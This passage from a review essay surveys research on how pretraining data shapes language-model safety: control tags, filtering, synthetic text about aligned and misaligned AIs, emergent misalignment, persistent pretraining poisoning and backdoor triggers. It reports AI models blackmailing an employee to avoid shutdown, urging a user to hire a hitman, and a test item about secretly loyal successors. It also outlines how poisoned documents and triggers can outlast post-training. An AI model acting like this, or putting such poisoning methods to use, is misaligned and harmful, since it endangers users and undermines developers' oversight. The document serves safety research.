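In Huber's model, the learner doesn't know which distribution a document came from. Control tags are meant to supply this information. A classifier marks suspect text, the model learns from both marked and unmarked text, and the developer then asks it for the unmarked or approved kind. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites an early version by Korbak and colleagues (2023), which conditioned pretraining on scores for human preferences. In models with around 100 million parameters, this led to less toxic text than fine-tuning did.

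A tag is only as reliable as the classifier that assigns it. If the classifier misses a tenth of the harmful text, that text stays among the untagged documents, which are then as contaminated as a dataset filtered with the same classifier. A false alarm does less damage than it would under filtering, because the model can still learn facts and grammar from a wrongly tagged page. However, anyone who can add the tag to a prompt can use it to request harmful text.

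Maini and colleagues combined tags with filtering and rewriting in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They graded web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated them according to grade:

- A language model rewrote pages graded 1 to 3 in forms such as lessons or conversations that explain the harm. One example turns a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a talk between a parent and a child.
- Pages graded 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives a reason.
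- A further step turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which the researchers call moral education.

In tagged pretraining, researchers inserted copies of a warning token at random positions in unsafe text, totaling 5% of the text's length. An ideal model should assign the warning a probability of about 5% as the next token in text that is certainly unsafe, and a lower probability where safe text is also likely. This probability works as a running estimate of the local contamination rate. When the model generates text, the researchers' search procedure keeps several possible continuations, discards the half with the highest probability of a warning, and chooses the most likely of the rest.

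The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. All of them had gone through the same kind of safety training, after which they complied less than 2% of the time. They had then been fine-tuned on harmless mathematics problems, which weakened the effect of the safety training.

| Pretraining | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages graded 0 | 43.8% |
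| Grade 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 23.0% |
| The same, with tags and the search procedure | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly less safe, which Maini and colleagues attribute to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their table it lowered the rate by only 2.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. The paper's text gives a rate of 20.0% after moral education, which would make that reduction 5.1 points. Because they added the components in one order, the figures don't show what each would achieve alone.

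The tags and the search together produced the biggest drop, 14.7 points. The search needs the tags, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the tags would help with ordinary sampling. When the researchers added the tags only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, so the model seems to need many tagged examples from pretraining.

### One filter for many learners

A public corpus such as FineWeb has one publisher and many users, whose training methods the publisher doesn't know. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, study an easier version of this problem, in which a filter F has to serve a list of learners specified in advance. They judge the filter by the learner that does worst:

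R(F) = max over learners l of R(l(F(S)), θ),

where S is the contaminated sample and R measures the error in estimating θ. In one coin-tossing example, a filter exists that lets the best learner reach an error of order ε², but no filter can keep the worst learner's error below a fixed constant.

They also give a positive result for estimating the centre of a bell curve. The learners treat small deviations as the mean does and large ones more as the median does, with a setting δ that marks the boundary between the two. When the filter removes the extreme values at both ends, the worst squared error is at most of order

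(ε² + 1/n)σ² + max δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the clean data and n the sample size. The first part is the usual robust error, and the second comes from the least robust learner on the list. In experiments with census records and small images, sharing one filter led to significantly worse results than choosing a filter for each learner. Minchev and colleagues argue that sharing can still pay for large datasets, because filtering them repeatedly is expensive.

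Language models show a similar conflict. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, quality filters mostly helped the smallest models but eventually held back the larger ones. A dataset publisher could serve both by attaching a score to each document and letting developers decide how to use it.

### How far the tests have gone

Of these methods, rewriting and tagging have had the most realistic tests. Besides the work by Maini and colleagues, Sam and colleagues used refusals and rewritten passages in the 600-billion-token training runs described earlier. Pretraining tests of the truncation methods were much smaller, using GPT-2 Large and 100 million words of Wikipedia. Ghitu and Wicker tested voting with 500 language models, but only in fine-tuning. Gradient-based outlier removal has strong theoretical support but no comparable demonstration in language-model pretraining.

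*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes how well language models tolerate noise in pretraining as still largely unexplored. It proposes a short first stage of training on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences from random neural networks. With 15% noise in the later data, a one-billion-parameter model prepared this way reached the usual final loss with 49% fewer pretraining tokens. The model learned better from noisy text, but a lower loss doesn't mean a model is less likely to imitate harmful text.

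## How text about AI systems shapes an assistant's behaviour

Most conversations with an assistant open with a system prompt, an instruction from the developer that users rarely see. It usually tells the model what it is, as in "You are a helpful AI assistant". The model then continues a text whose speaker is an AI, so the most relevant training data is text that shows how AIs speak and act. Suppose that 0.1% of a corpus describes AIs that must choose between obeying their developers and protecting themselves, and that in half of that text the AI chooses badly. The bad choices make up only 0.05% of the corpus, but the local contamination rate is 50% for a prompt that puts the model in the same position.

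Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, share the view behind Minder and colleagues' work that the assistant grows out of personas learned in pretraining. In a summary of this view, Anthropic says that being an AI currently comes with "concerning baggage", such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Safety researchers add to these portrayals whenever they describe how an AI might deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns to predict such behaviour from AIs may produce it when a prompt casts the model as an AI. Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay.

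### Removing and adding text about AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis with 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining with longer and better documents. The midtraining data included multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test format.

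The test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. Random guessing would pick the misaligned option about 50% of the time.

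For one model, the researchers used a word list to remove text about AI, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The list was deliberately broad, and removed neutral technical writing as well as stories about evil robots. For other models, they kept the natural text and added synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and film plots. For each Article question, there were about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation made the misaligned choice, and about as many in which it made the aligned one. Each of these models received only one kind, which made up about 1% of its training data. The Textbook questions had no matching documents.

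The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. The last column gives results after post-training, with a system prompt that describes the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the training data | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
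| Misaligned-AI text added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| The same, in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| The same, in a final billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Aligned-AI text added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| The same, in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, in a final billion tokens | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

On the Article questions, filtering lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, and aligned text lowered it to 9%. Misaligned text raised it only to 51%. Filtering and aligned text also lowered the rate on the held-out Textbook questions, but misaligned text added throughout training did not change it.

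The filtered model was trained on very little text about AIs and still chose the misaligned option 31% of the time. Much of the baseline's 45% must therefore have other causes, perhaps stories about people or difficulty with the questions. The baseline also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position, which pulls a score towards 50%, so the real benefit of filtering may be smaller than 14 points.

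Post-training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It narrowed but did not remove the differences between the models. The model trained with misaligned text throughout ended up less misaligned than the baseline, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. Models trained on the same kind of text late in training ended up more misaligned than the baseline. Another 728 million tokens of training on Python code and multiple-choice questions left all these levels roughly unchanged.

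Aligned text lowered the post-trained models' average score across seven tests of general ability by two to four points. Models may also be able to reach a low score on the Article questions without it. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models of similar size trained without this synthetic text, scored 8% and 13% on those questions with the same system prompt.

### Do the numbers fit a local mixture?

If the mixture account is right, each model's score should be an average of what the natural text and the synthetic text predict. Let m be the misaligned rate without synthetic text, and let s be the synthetic share of the text that resembles a question. If the AIs in the added documents always make the aligned choice, the new rate is

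(1 − s)m,

and if they always make the misaligned choice, it is

(1 − s)m + s.

Aligned text lowered the rate from 45% to 9%, which requires s to be 80%, but misaligned text raised it only from 45% to 51%, which requires s to be 11%. The researchers added equal amounts of the two kinds of text, for the same questions. If s were 80% for both, misaligned text would have raised the rate to 89%, and if s were 11% for both, aligned text would have lowered it only to 40%.

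Each of these shares is plausible by itself. The word list removed about 46.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data. If all of that text resembles the questions, 5 billion synthetic tokens would make up about 10% of the relevant total. If only 1.25 billion of the removed tokens resemble them, the synthetic share would be 80%. But the account can't explain why the amount of relevant natural text should be so much larger for one kind of addition than for the other.

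The gap is smaller when the synthetic text arrives late. These are the values of s that the formulas require:

| When the text was added | Aligned, Article | Misaligned, Article | Aligned, Textbook | Misaligned, Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 79% | 11% | 85% | 1% |
| Midtraining only | 87% | 41% | 89% | 33% |
| Final billion tokens | 98% | 52% | 98% | 47% |

The models that saw synthetic text only late in training saw about 500 million tokens of it, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that saw it throughout. Treating the training data as a mixture ignores the order of the text, which evidently matters. Half of the final billion tokens were synthetic, and recent text may have more influence.

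Recency doesn't explain all the results. The model with misaligned text throughout training saw the same synthetic documents in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, and had already seen 5 billion tokens of the same kind, yet it was less misaligned (51% against 67%). More misaligned text should not have produced less misaligned behaviour, whether influence depends on the share of misaligned documents or on their number. The less misaligned model's misalignment rate had dropped sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Multiple-choice questions entered the data at that stage, so learning the format may have changed the model's answers. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation, and since they trained only one model for each condition, some of the difference may be chance.

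### Why aligned text had more effect

The size of the effect may depend partly on how the test counts answers. In a personality test in the same paper, a model's answer is the letter with the highest probability. If the main test worked the same way, a small change in probabilities could flip many answers. For example, if natural text gave the misaligned option a probability of 55%, the answer would flip once s passed 9%, so the real local share could be well below 80%. But this doesn't explain the asymmetry, because a question at 45% would flip just as easily in the other direction.

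The wording of the options may favour aligned answers. The misaligned options often admit to deception or self-interest, and GPT-5.2 could distinguish them from the aligned ones almost perfectly. It chose the misaligned options less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. In ordinary multiple-choice material, the right answer is usually the one a teacher would approve of. Documents about well-behaved AIs would reinforce the habit of choosing such answers, whereas the same habit would work against the effect of documents about badly behaved AIs.

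Novelty may also explain part of the effect. Natural text describes many dangerous AIs but few that face a serious temptation and resist it. The aligned documents often show an AI considering a misaligned action and then rejecting it, so they may have given the model examples of a character that was rare in its other training data. The misaligned documents mostly repeated a common one. This would also help explain why adding aligned text worked better than filtering, which left the model with almost no examples of AIs in such situations.

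The close match between the documents and the test probably made the effects larger. With thousands of documents per question, the training data in effect contained the answers to the Article questions many times. The Textbook results rule out simple memorisation, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same risks. Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories were much less effective than the targeted documents. That fits the local account, since a loyal companion has little in common with an AI designing its successor. The 9% result therefore doesn't show what pleasant stories about AI in general would achieve.

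### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model never did. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It contradicts the simplest version of the local account, in which a model is like a table with a separate row of predictions for each context, and new text changes only the rows it resembles.

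The training examples included no questions about marriage, so they made up none of the text in that context, and a purely local analysis predicts no change. The persona account offers a reason for one. Suppose the model's answer to a prompt x is a mixture of what an ordinary assistant A and a malicious assistant B would write:

P(y | x) = (1 − w)A(y | x) + wB(y | x).

A local analysis gives each context its own weight w, which only similar text can change. If the network instead uses a similar w in many contexts, flawed code can also raise w for questions about marriage. A shared w of 20% would produce the observed rate if B always gave misaligned answers.

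Control experiments support this reading. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Flawed code is a sign of malice only if nobody requested it. Anthropic similarly reports that when a model learned to cheat on tasks in training, explicitly asking for the cheating prevented broader misalignment. The company compares this to a child playing a bully in a school play.

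Still, the coding examples fit an assistant that is malicious only when it writes code just as well as one that is malicious in general. Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the user Michael was similarly ambiguous, and the trait spread differently depending on what other data the model saw. Context also keeps some influence, since Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted as Python code, even from models that had seemed unaffected when asked the original questions.

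Studies of models' internal states suggest that pretraining helps determine where misalignment spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its internal states before harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also moved the internal states for training and test prompts in overlapping directions, although the prompts were about different subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads were in the same places in every model it compared, although the models were trained on different harmful datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already has.

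If that persona came mainly from text about evil AIs, removing that text should offer some protection. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and every model became broadly misaligned, including the filtered model and the one with aligned text. The persona may therefore come more from text about malicious or reckless people. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

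Researchers disagree about how general the phenomenon is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. They say stopping fine-tuning earlier can often prevent it, whereas Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would be enough. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the results depended heavily on minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent cure came from a difference in response length.

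Some earlier tests may also have mixed up different effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and separates new misaligned behaviour from lost ability and from faults the model already had. It describes the cause of the broad generalisation as unresolved. The persona account is the most natural explanation of the control experiments, but it doesn't predict which models will be affected.

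### What AI developers have reported

In a test using a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. Anthropic attributed Claude's behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

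Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical report behind the claim. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in post-training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats, while the blackmail test has the model act on its own with software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI.

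In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had changed the character called Claude more than the model's idea of AIs in general. The researchers also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards.

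None of this shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. Nobody removed the fiction and retrained the model, and a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned text cut misaligned choices by 36 points, while removing nearly all text about AI cut them by only 14. If they had tested only the additions, natural text about AI would have looked far more harmful than it was.

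In post-training, Kutasov and colleagues also used 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma. This lowered misaligned behaviour to about 1% across three tests, including the blackmail one. They needed about 85 million tokens to get the same result with scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Similarity to the tests was therefore a poor guide to how much the data would help, at least when the examples also explained the assistant's reasons.

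The low blackmail rates of newer Claude models are weaker evidence than these experiments. Silicon Canals cites a footnote in which Anthropic says that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test. The experiments avoid this problem because they used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* treats pretraining as a minority influence on a model's alignment. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. This is a fair description of ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about unusual situations that post-training did not cover, where Kutasov and colleagues locate the problem.

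OpenAI's results are less encouraging than Anthropic's. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) cites a March report in which OpenAI researchers found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when they trained a model to reason. The documents also brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Differences in the documents and in post-training could explain the discrepancy.

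Baines and colleagues ran experiments in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. They first trained models on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only some of its rules. One model followed the other rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. In another model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those rules in the documents with general descriptions. This strengthens the suspicion that Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents worked so well because they contained worked examples of the choices in the test.

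In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives equally well, and a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured the lowest price instead, the rate fell to 13%. Those examples were only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but no others distinguished the two motives. When asked about the charter in conversation, the model still endorsed it about as often as before.

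## Which learned behaviours survive later training

In the charter experiment, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, partly because the examples came later. Robust statistics cannot account for this effect of order, because the mean, the median and the filter give the same answer whatever order the samples arrive in. Huber's statistician never knows which samples are clean, but a language model developer has a small set they trust. Developers train models in stages and choose the last stage's data with care, so they can use the trusted set last.

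### What a pooled estimate predicts

The simplest way to apply the earlier theory is to ignore the stages and pool the data. If pretraining supplies N tokens and post-training supplies M, the ideal model's distribution is

P_pooled = (N·P_pre + M·P_post) / (N + M).

The models that Maini and colleagues trained complied with harmful requests less than 2% of the time after safety training. Safety training would have much less effect if every training token had equal influence on a model's behaviour. For example, if a base model complied with 80% of harmful requests after 600 billion tokens of pretraining, and post-training added 60 million tokens in which the assistant always refuses, the new data would make up 0.01% of the total and compliance would fall only to 79.99%.

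Counting only similar text brings the estimate closer. If just 6 million of the pretraining tokens look like conversations with an assistant, post-training supplies 91% of the text in that context, and the predicted rate is about 7%. But when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on school mathematics problems, compliance with harmful requests rose to 38.8% in the model pretrained on unfiltered web text. Counting only similar text doesn't explain this rise. The mathematics problems have nothing to do with harmful requests, so the pooled estimate predicts no change in how a model answers them. That dataset contains 7,500 examples and 4 million tokens, according to Manifund's research proposal *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*.

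Training departs from the pooled estimate because each update starts from the current parameters and uses only the current batch. Take a single parameter θ that pretraining leaves at θ_pre, and suppose the later data favour θ_post. If each relevant update closes a fraction a of the remaining gap, then after k of them

θ_k = (1 − a)^k θ_pre + [1 − (1 − a)^k] θ_post.

If each update gives new data a weight of a = 0.1%, then after k = 5,000 updates to a parameter, pretraining keeps a weight of only 0.7%, whether the corpus had a billion tokens or ten trillion. If only 1% of those updates affect the parameter, k is 50 and pretraining keeps 95%. If none do, it keeps its full weight. This suggests that a behaviour survives if later training does not cover the contexts where it appears. Real networks use the same parameters in many contexts, so this needs testing.

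### Poison that outlasted post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data. An attacker could plausibly poison that much, since earlier research estimated that one could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a snapshot, which would be almost 0.3% of a corpus like theirs.

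The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. An attacker would not know which markers the developer uses to separate the speakers, so the researchers used the formats of five other models. They then post-trained every model on helpful conversations and safe answers, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO, the preference method described earlier. They tested four attacks:

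- **Gibberish.** After a trigger, the poisoned models wrote nonsense in response to as many as 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, nothing distinguished them from clean models.
- **Prompt repetition.** After a trigger, the model was supposed to repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. In models above a billion parameters, this revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten attack on clean models did.
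- **False or biased preferences.** This attack had no trigger. The documents favoured one side in 50 product comparisons and the wrong side in 50 factual ones, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers on questions they had not seen.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** After a trigger, the model was supposed to answer requests it would normally refuse. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones.

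The last result is ambiguous. The trigger still changed the models' answers drastically, often making them incoherent, so post-training had not erased its effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with so little pretraining may not have been capable enough to learn coherent harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates. It clearly survived post-training when 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, was poisoned, and it worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so we can't tell from these runs whether the share of poisoned data matters or the absolute amount. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the amount matters, and their attack succeeded with 420,000 poisoned tokens, which is similar to the one million tokens here. Souly and colleagues also found that backdoors fade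 during long training on clean data, so Zhang and colleagues' results establish survival only through a fairly short post-training.

The fourth attack failed, whereas Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had found in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training did not remove planted backdoors. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) notes that such behaviours can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

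*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can miss a behaviour someone has hidden in a model, but it is weak evidence that ordinary abuse or misinformation produces hidden behaviour of this kind. Ordinary harmful web text does not pair a single trigger with a set response, and it is scattered among trillions of other tokens instead of concentrated just before safety training.

### Do models spring back?

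A stronger claim is that models tend to return to whatever they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They start from the equivalence between prediction and compression: a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. They then ask how well one model can compress a large pretraining set D₁, a small alignment set D₂ and a still smaller later set D₃ together. As D₃ grows, the fit to the first two worsens, and the damage is inversely proportional to their sizes:

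|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂,

where ΔKL is the increase in the divergence between the model's distribution and that dataset. They compare the datasets to two springs in series, of which the softer one stretches more. If D₁ is a million times larger than D₂, further training should distort the aligned behaviour about a million times as much as the pretrained behaviour, ignoring constants.

The derivation has the same flaw as the pooled estimate, because all three datasets are compressed at once, without regard to their order. If training worked that way, the alignment set would hardly have affected the model to begin with. The proof also assumes a particular distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main theoretical limitation.

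The paper's experiments don't depend on its derivation. The first experiment saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on text generated by later ones, and later checkpoints on text generated by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was only 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions use different texts, so part of the difference may come from how predictable each checkpoint's text is.

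The second experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models. It was also steeper in versions of one small model that had seen more pretraining data, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's predictions contribute most to the reversal.

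Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that misaligned models spring back too. After fine-tuning on misaligned answers, a few steps on harmless data removed most of the bad behaviour. Their theory divides the effect of each update into a push from the new data and a rebound that depends on the model's current state. In the simplest case, where training on one token doesn't affect the others, the rebound is

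−S·c₊ + (1 − S)·c₋.

S is the probability of an aligned answer, and c₊ and c₋ measure how narrowly the model's aligned and misaligned answers concentrate on particular wordings. If both equal c, the rebound is c(1 − 2S), which is −0.9c when 95% of answers are aligned and +0.9c when 5% are, so it works against whichever behaviour is more common. In the experiments, both kinds of model returned towards their starting point, which is compatible with a pull towards pretraining but not with a special pull towards harm.

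The formula also implies that narrow training data make alignment less stable. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when later trained on instructions unrelated to safety.

Two other results count against a strong version of elasticity. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues for the view that early tendencies may be hard to overwrite, but the model Tice and colleagues trained with misaligned-AI text throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the baseline after post-training. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and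 that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Gains that persist under adversarial pressure may not survive further fine-tuning, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment is always superficial.

### Suppression and removal

A model may stop showing a behaviour because it has lost what the behaviour requires (removal), or because it still has what the behaviour requires but no longer uses it (suppression). The two look the same in an ordinary test, but a suppressed behaviour can come back quickly.

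In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely to separate what a model writes from what it can interpret. They pretrained a model on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on text with half of the rules deleted. The share of deleted rules in the model's own writing soon fell from 50% to almost zero. But the model could still interpret those rules correctly in text it read, and it lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

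New data suppress a learned behaviour by pushing the parameters steadily in one direction, so with learning rate η the parameters move a distance of about ηt in t steps. Random differences between batches remove the underlying representations, but these differences partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t. Moving a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps for suppression and d²/η² for removal. Luo and colleagues confirmed that the time to suppression was proportional to 1/η and the time to removal was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to removal.

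They repeated the test with a small model pretrained on English and French. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. If French returned to the data at that stage, the model recovered it immediately. Relearning became much harder only after its internal representations of French had begun to decay. In larger models trained to write code, only some cases showed the same gap between when a behaviour stopped and when it became much harder to relearn.

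Similar traces remain after safety training. Huang and colleagues compared models that had learned a behaviour and then lost it, matched so that all scored close to the original model. Those with more initial training on the behaviour relearned it faster. This also held for emergent misalignment, where a few steps on bad data could restore broad misbehaviour in a model that no longer seemed misaligned. If later training had simply returned the models to their pretrained state, they would all have relearned the behaviour at the same speed.

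Filtering keeps a model from ever learning the material, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted long retraining. Suppressing an ability during pretraining can be even harder to undo. *DETER* (2026) measures how much medical text a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. Among models of about a billion parameters, those whose medical ability was suppressed during pretraining needed 20 times as much of this text as filtered ones. A common unlearning method applied after pretraining gave little more protection than filtering.

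### When safety data should arrive

If the order of training matters, the point at which safety data enter pretraining should matter too. Sam and colleagues pretrained models on 600 billion tokens, adding refusals, rewritten harmful passages and, in some runs, warning tags from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and one pass through the mathematics problems that had weakened Maini and colleagues' models.

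The timing of the safety data made the clearest difference after the later training on mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the safest models had started receiving the data 20% of the way through pretraining, but with the search procedure that avoids warning tags, the safest had received it from the beginning. Early safety data did not make the models refuse more harmless requests under ordinary sampling, though such refusals rose slightly with the search.

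Models that start earlier also see more safety material. They had 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of training left when they began seeing it, and Sam and colleagues did not equalise the amounts. The difference in amount cannot fully explain the results, because models that started 20% of the way through training did better than those that started at the beginning under ordinary sampling. But it could explain why starting at 60% worked less well than starting at 20%.

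*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) held the amount of music data fixed and varied when models saw it. The 135-million-parameter models saw each text in a music collection exactly once, either mixed into pretraining or in a separate stage afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Models that saw all the music in the later stage predicted music text best at first, but after the chemistry training, models that had seen some of it during pretraining did better. All the models saw the same music texts overall, so no method that ignores order could have predicted the difference.

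In another experiment, every model trained on the music until it stopped improving. Early exposure then made almost no difference to the immediate results, but it reduced forgetting later, a benefit that a developer who tested only the finished model would have missed.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Maini and colleagues and an earlier paper by Sam and colleagues as evidence that behaviours from pretraining are harder to remove than those from post-training. This is a fair reading for safe behaviour. The experiments don't show whether harmful habits from pretraining are equally durable, because they tried to preserve good behaviour rather than remove bad behaviour.

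### Does coverage predict survival?

OpenAI's March 2026 report, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, provides a useful test of the coverage rule because it describes a model whose later training contained no safety data. Researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. They then trained the copies to reason, mostly on mathematics and code.

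The two copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions like those in the documents, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. They scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and the copy trained on the misaligned documents did better on another. When tested as agents, neither copy differed on average from a model trained without the documents. Scores on almost all the chat tests improved during the reasoning training, although none of that training was about safety.

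The table applies the rule to these and earlier results. A context counts as covered if later training showed the desired behaviour there, and a trigger counts as part of the context.

| Work | Behaviour | Did later training cover it? | Outcome | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish or prompt repetition after a trigger | No | Survived | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful compliance after a trigger | No | Not detectable | No |
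| Zhang and colleagues | Planted preferences, taught as chats | Hardly | Survived | Yes |
| Graf and colleagues | Planted preferences, taught in short passages | Hardly | Mostly disappeared in larger models | No |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching language | Yes, with opposing examples | Almost disappeared | Yes |
| Tice and colleagues | Choices learned from text about AIs | Partly | Weakened but remained | Yes |
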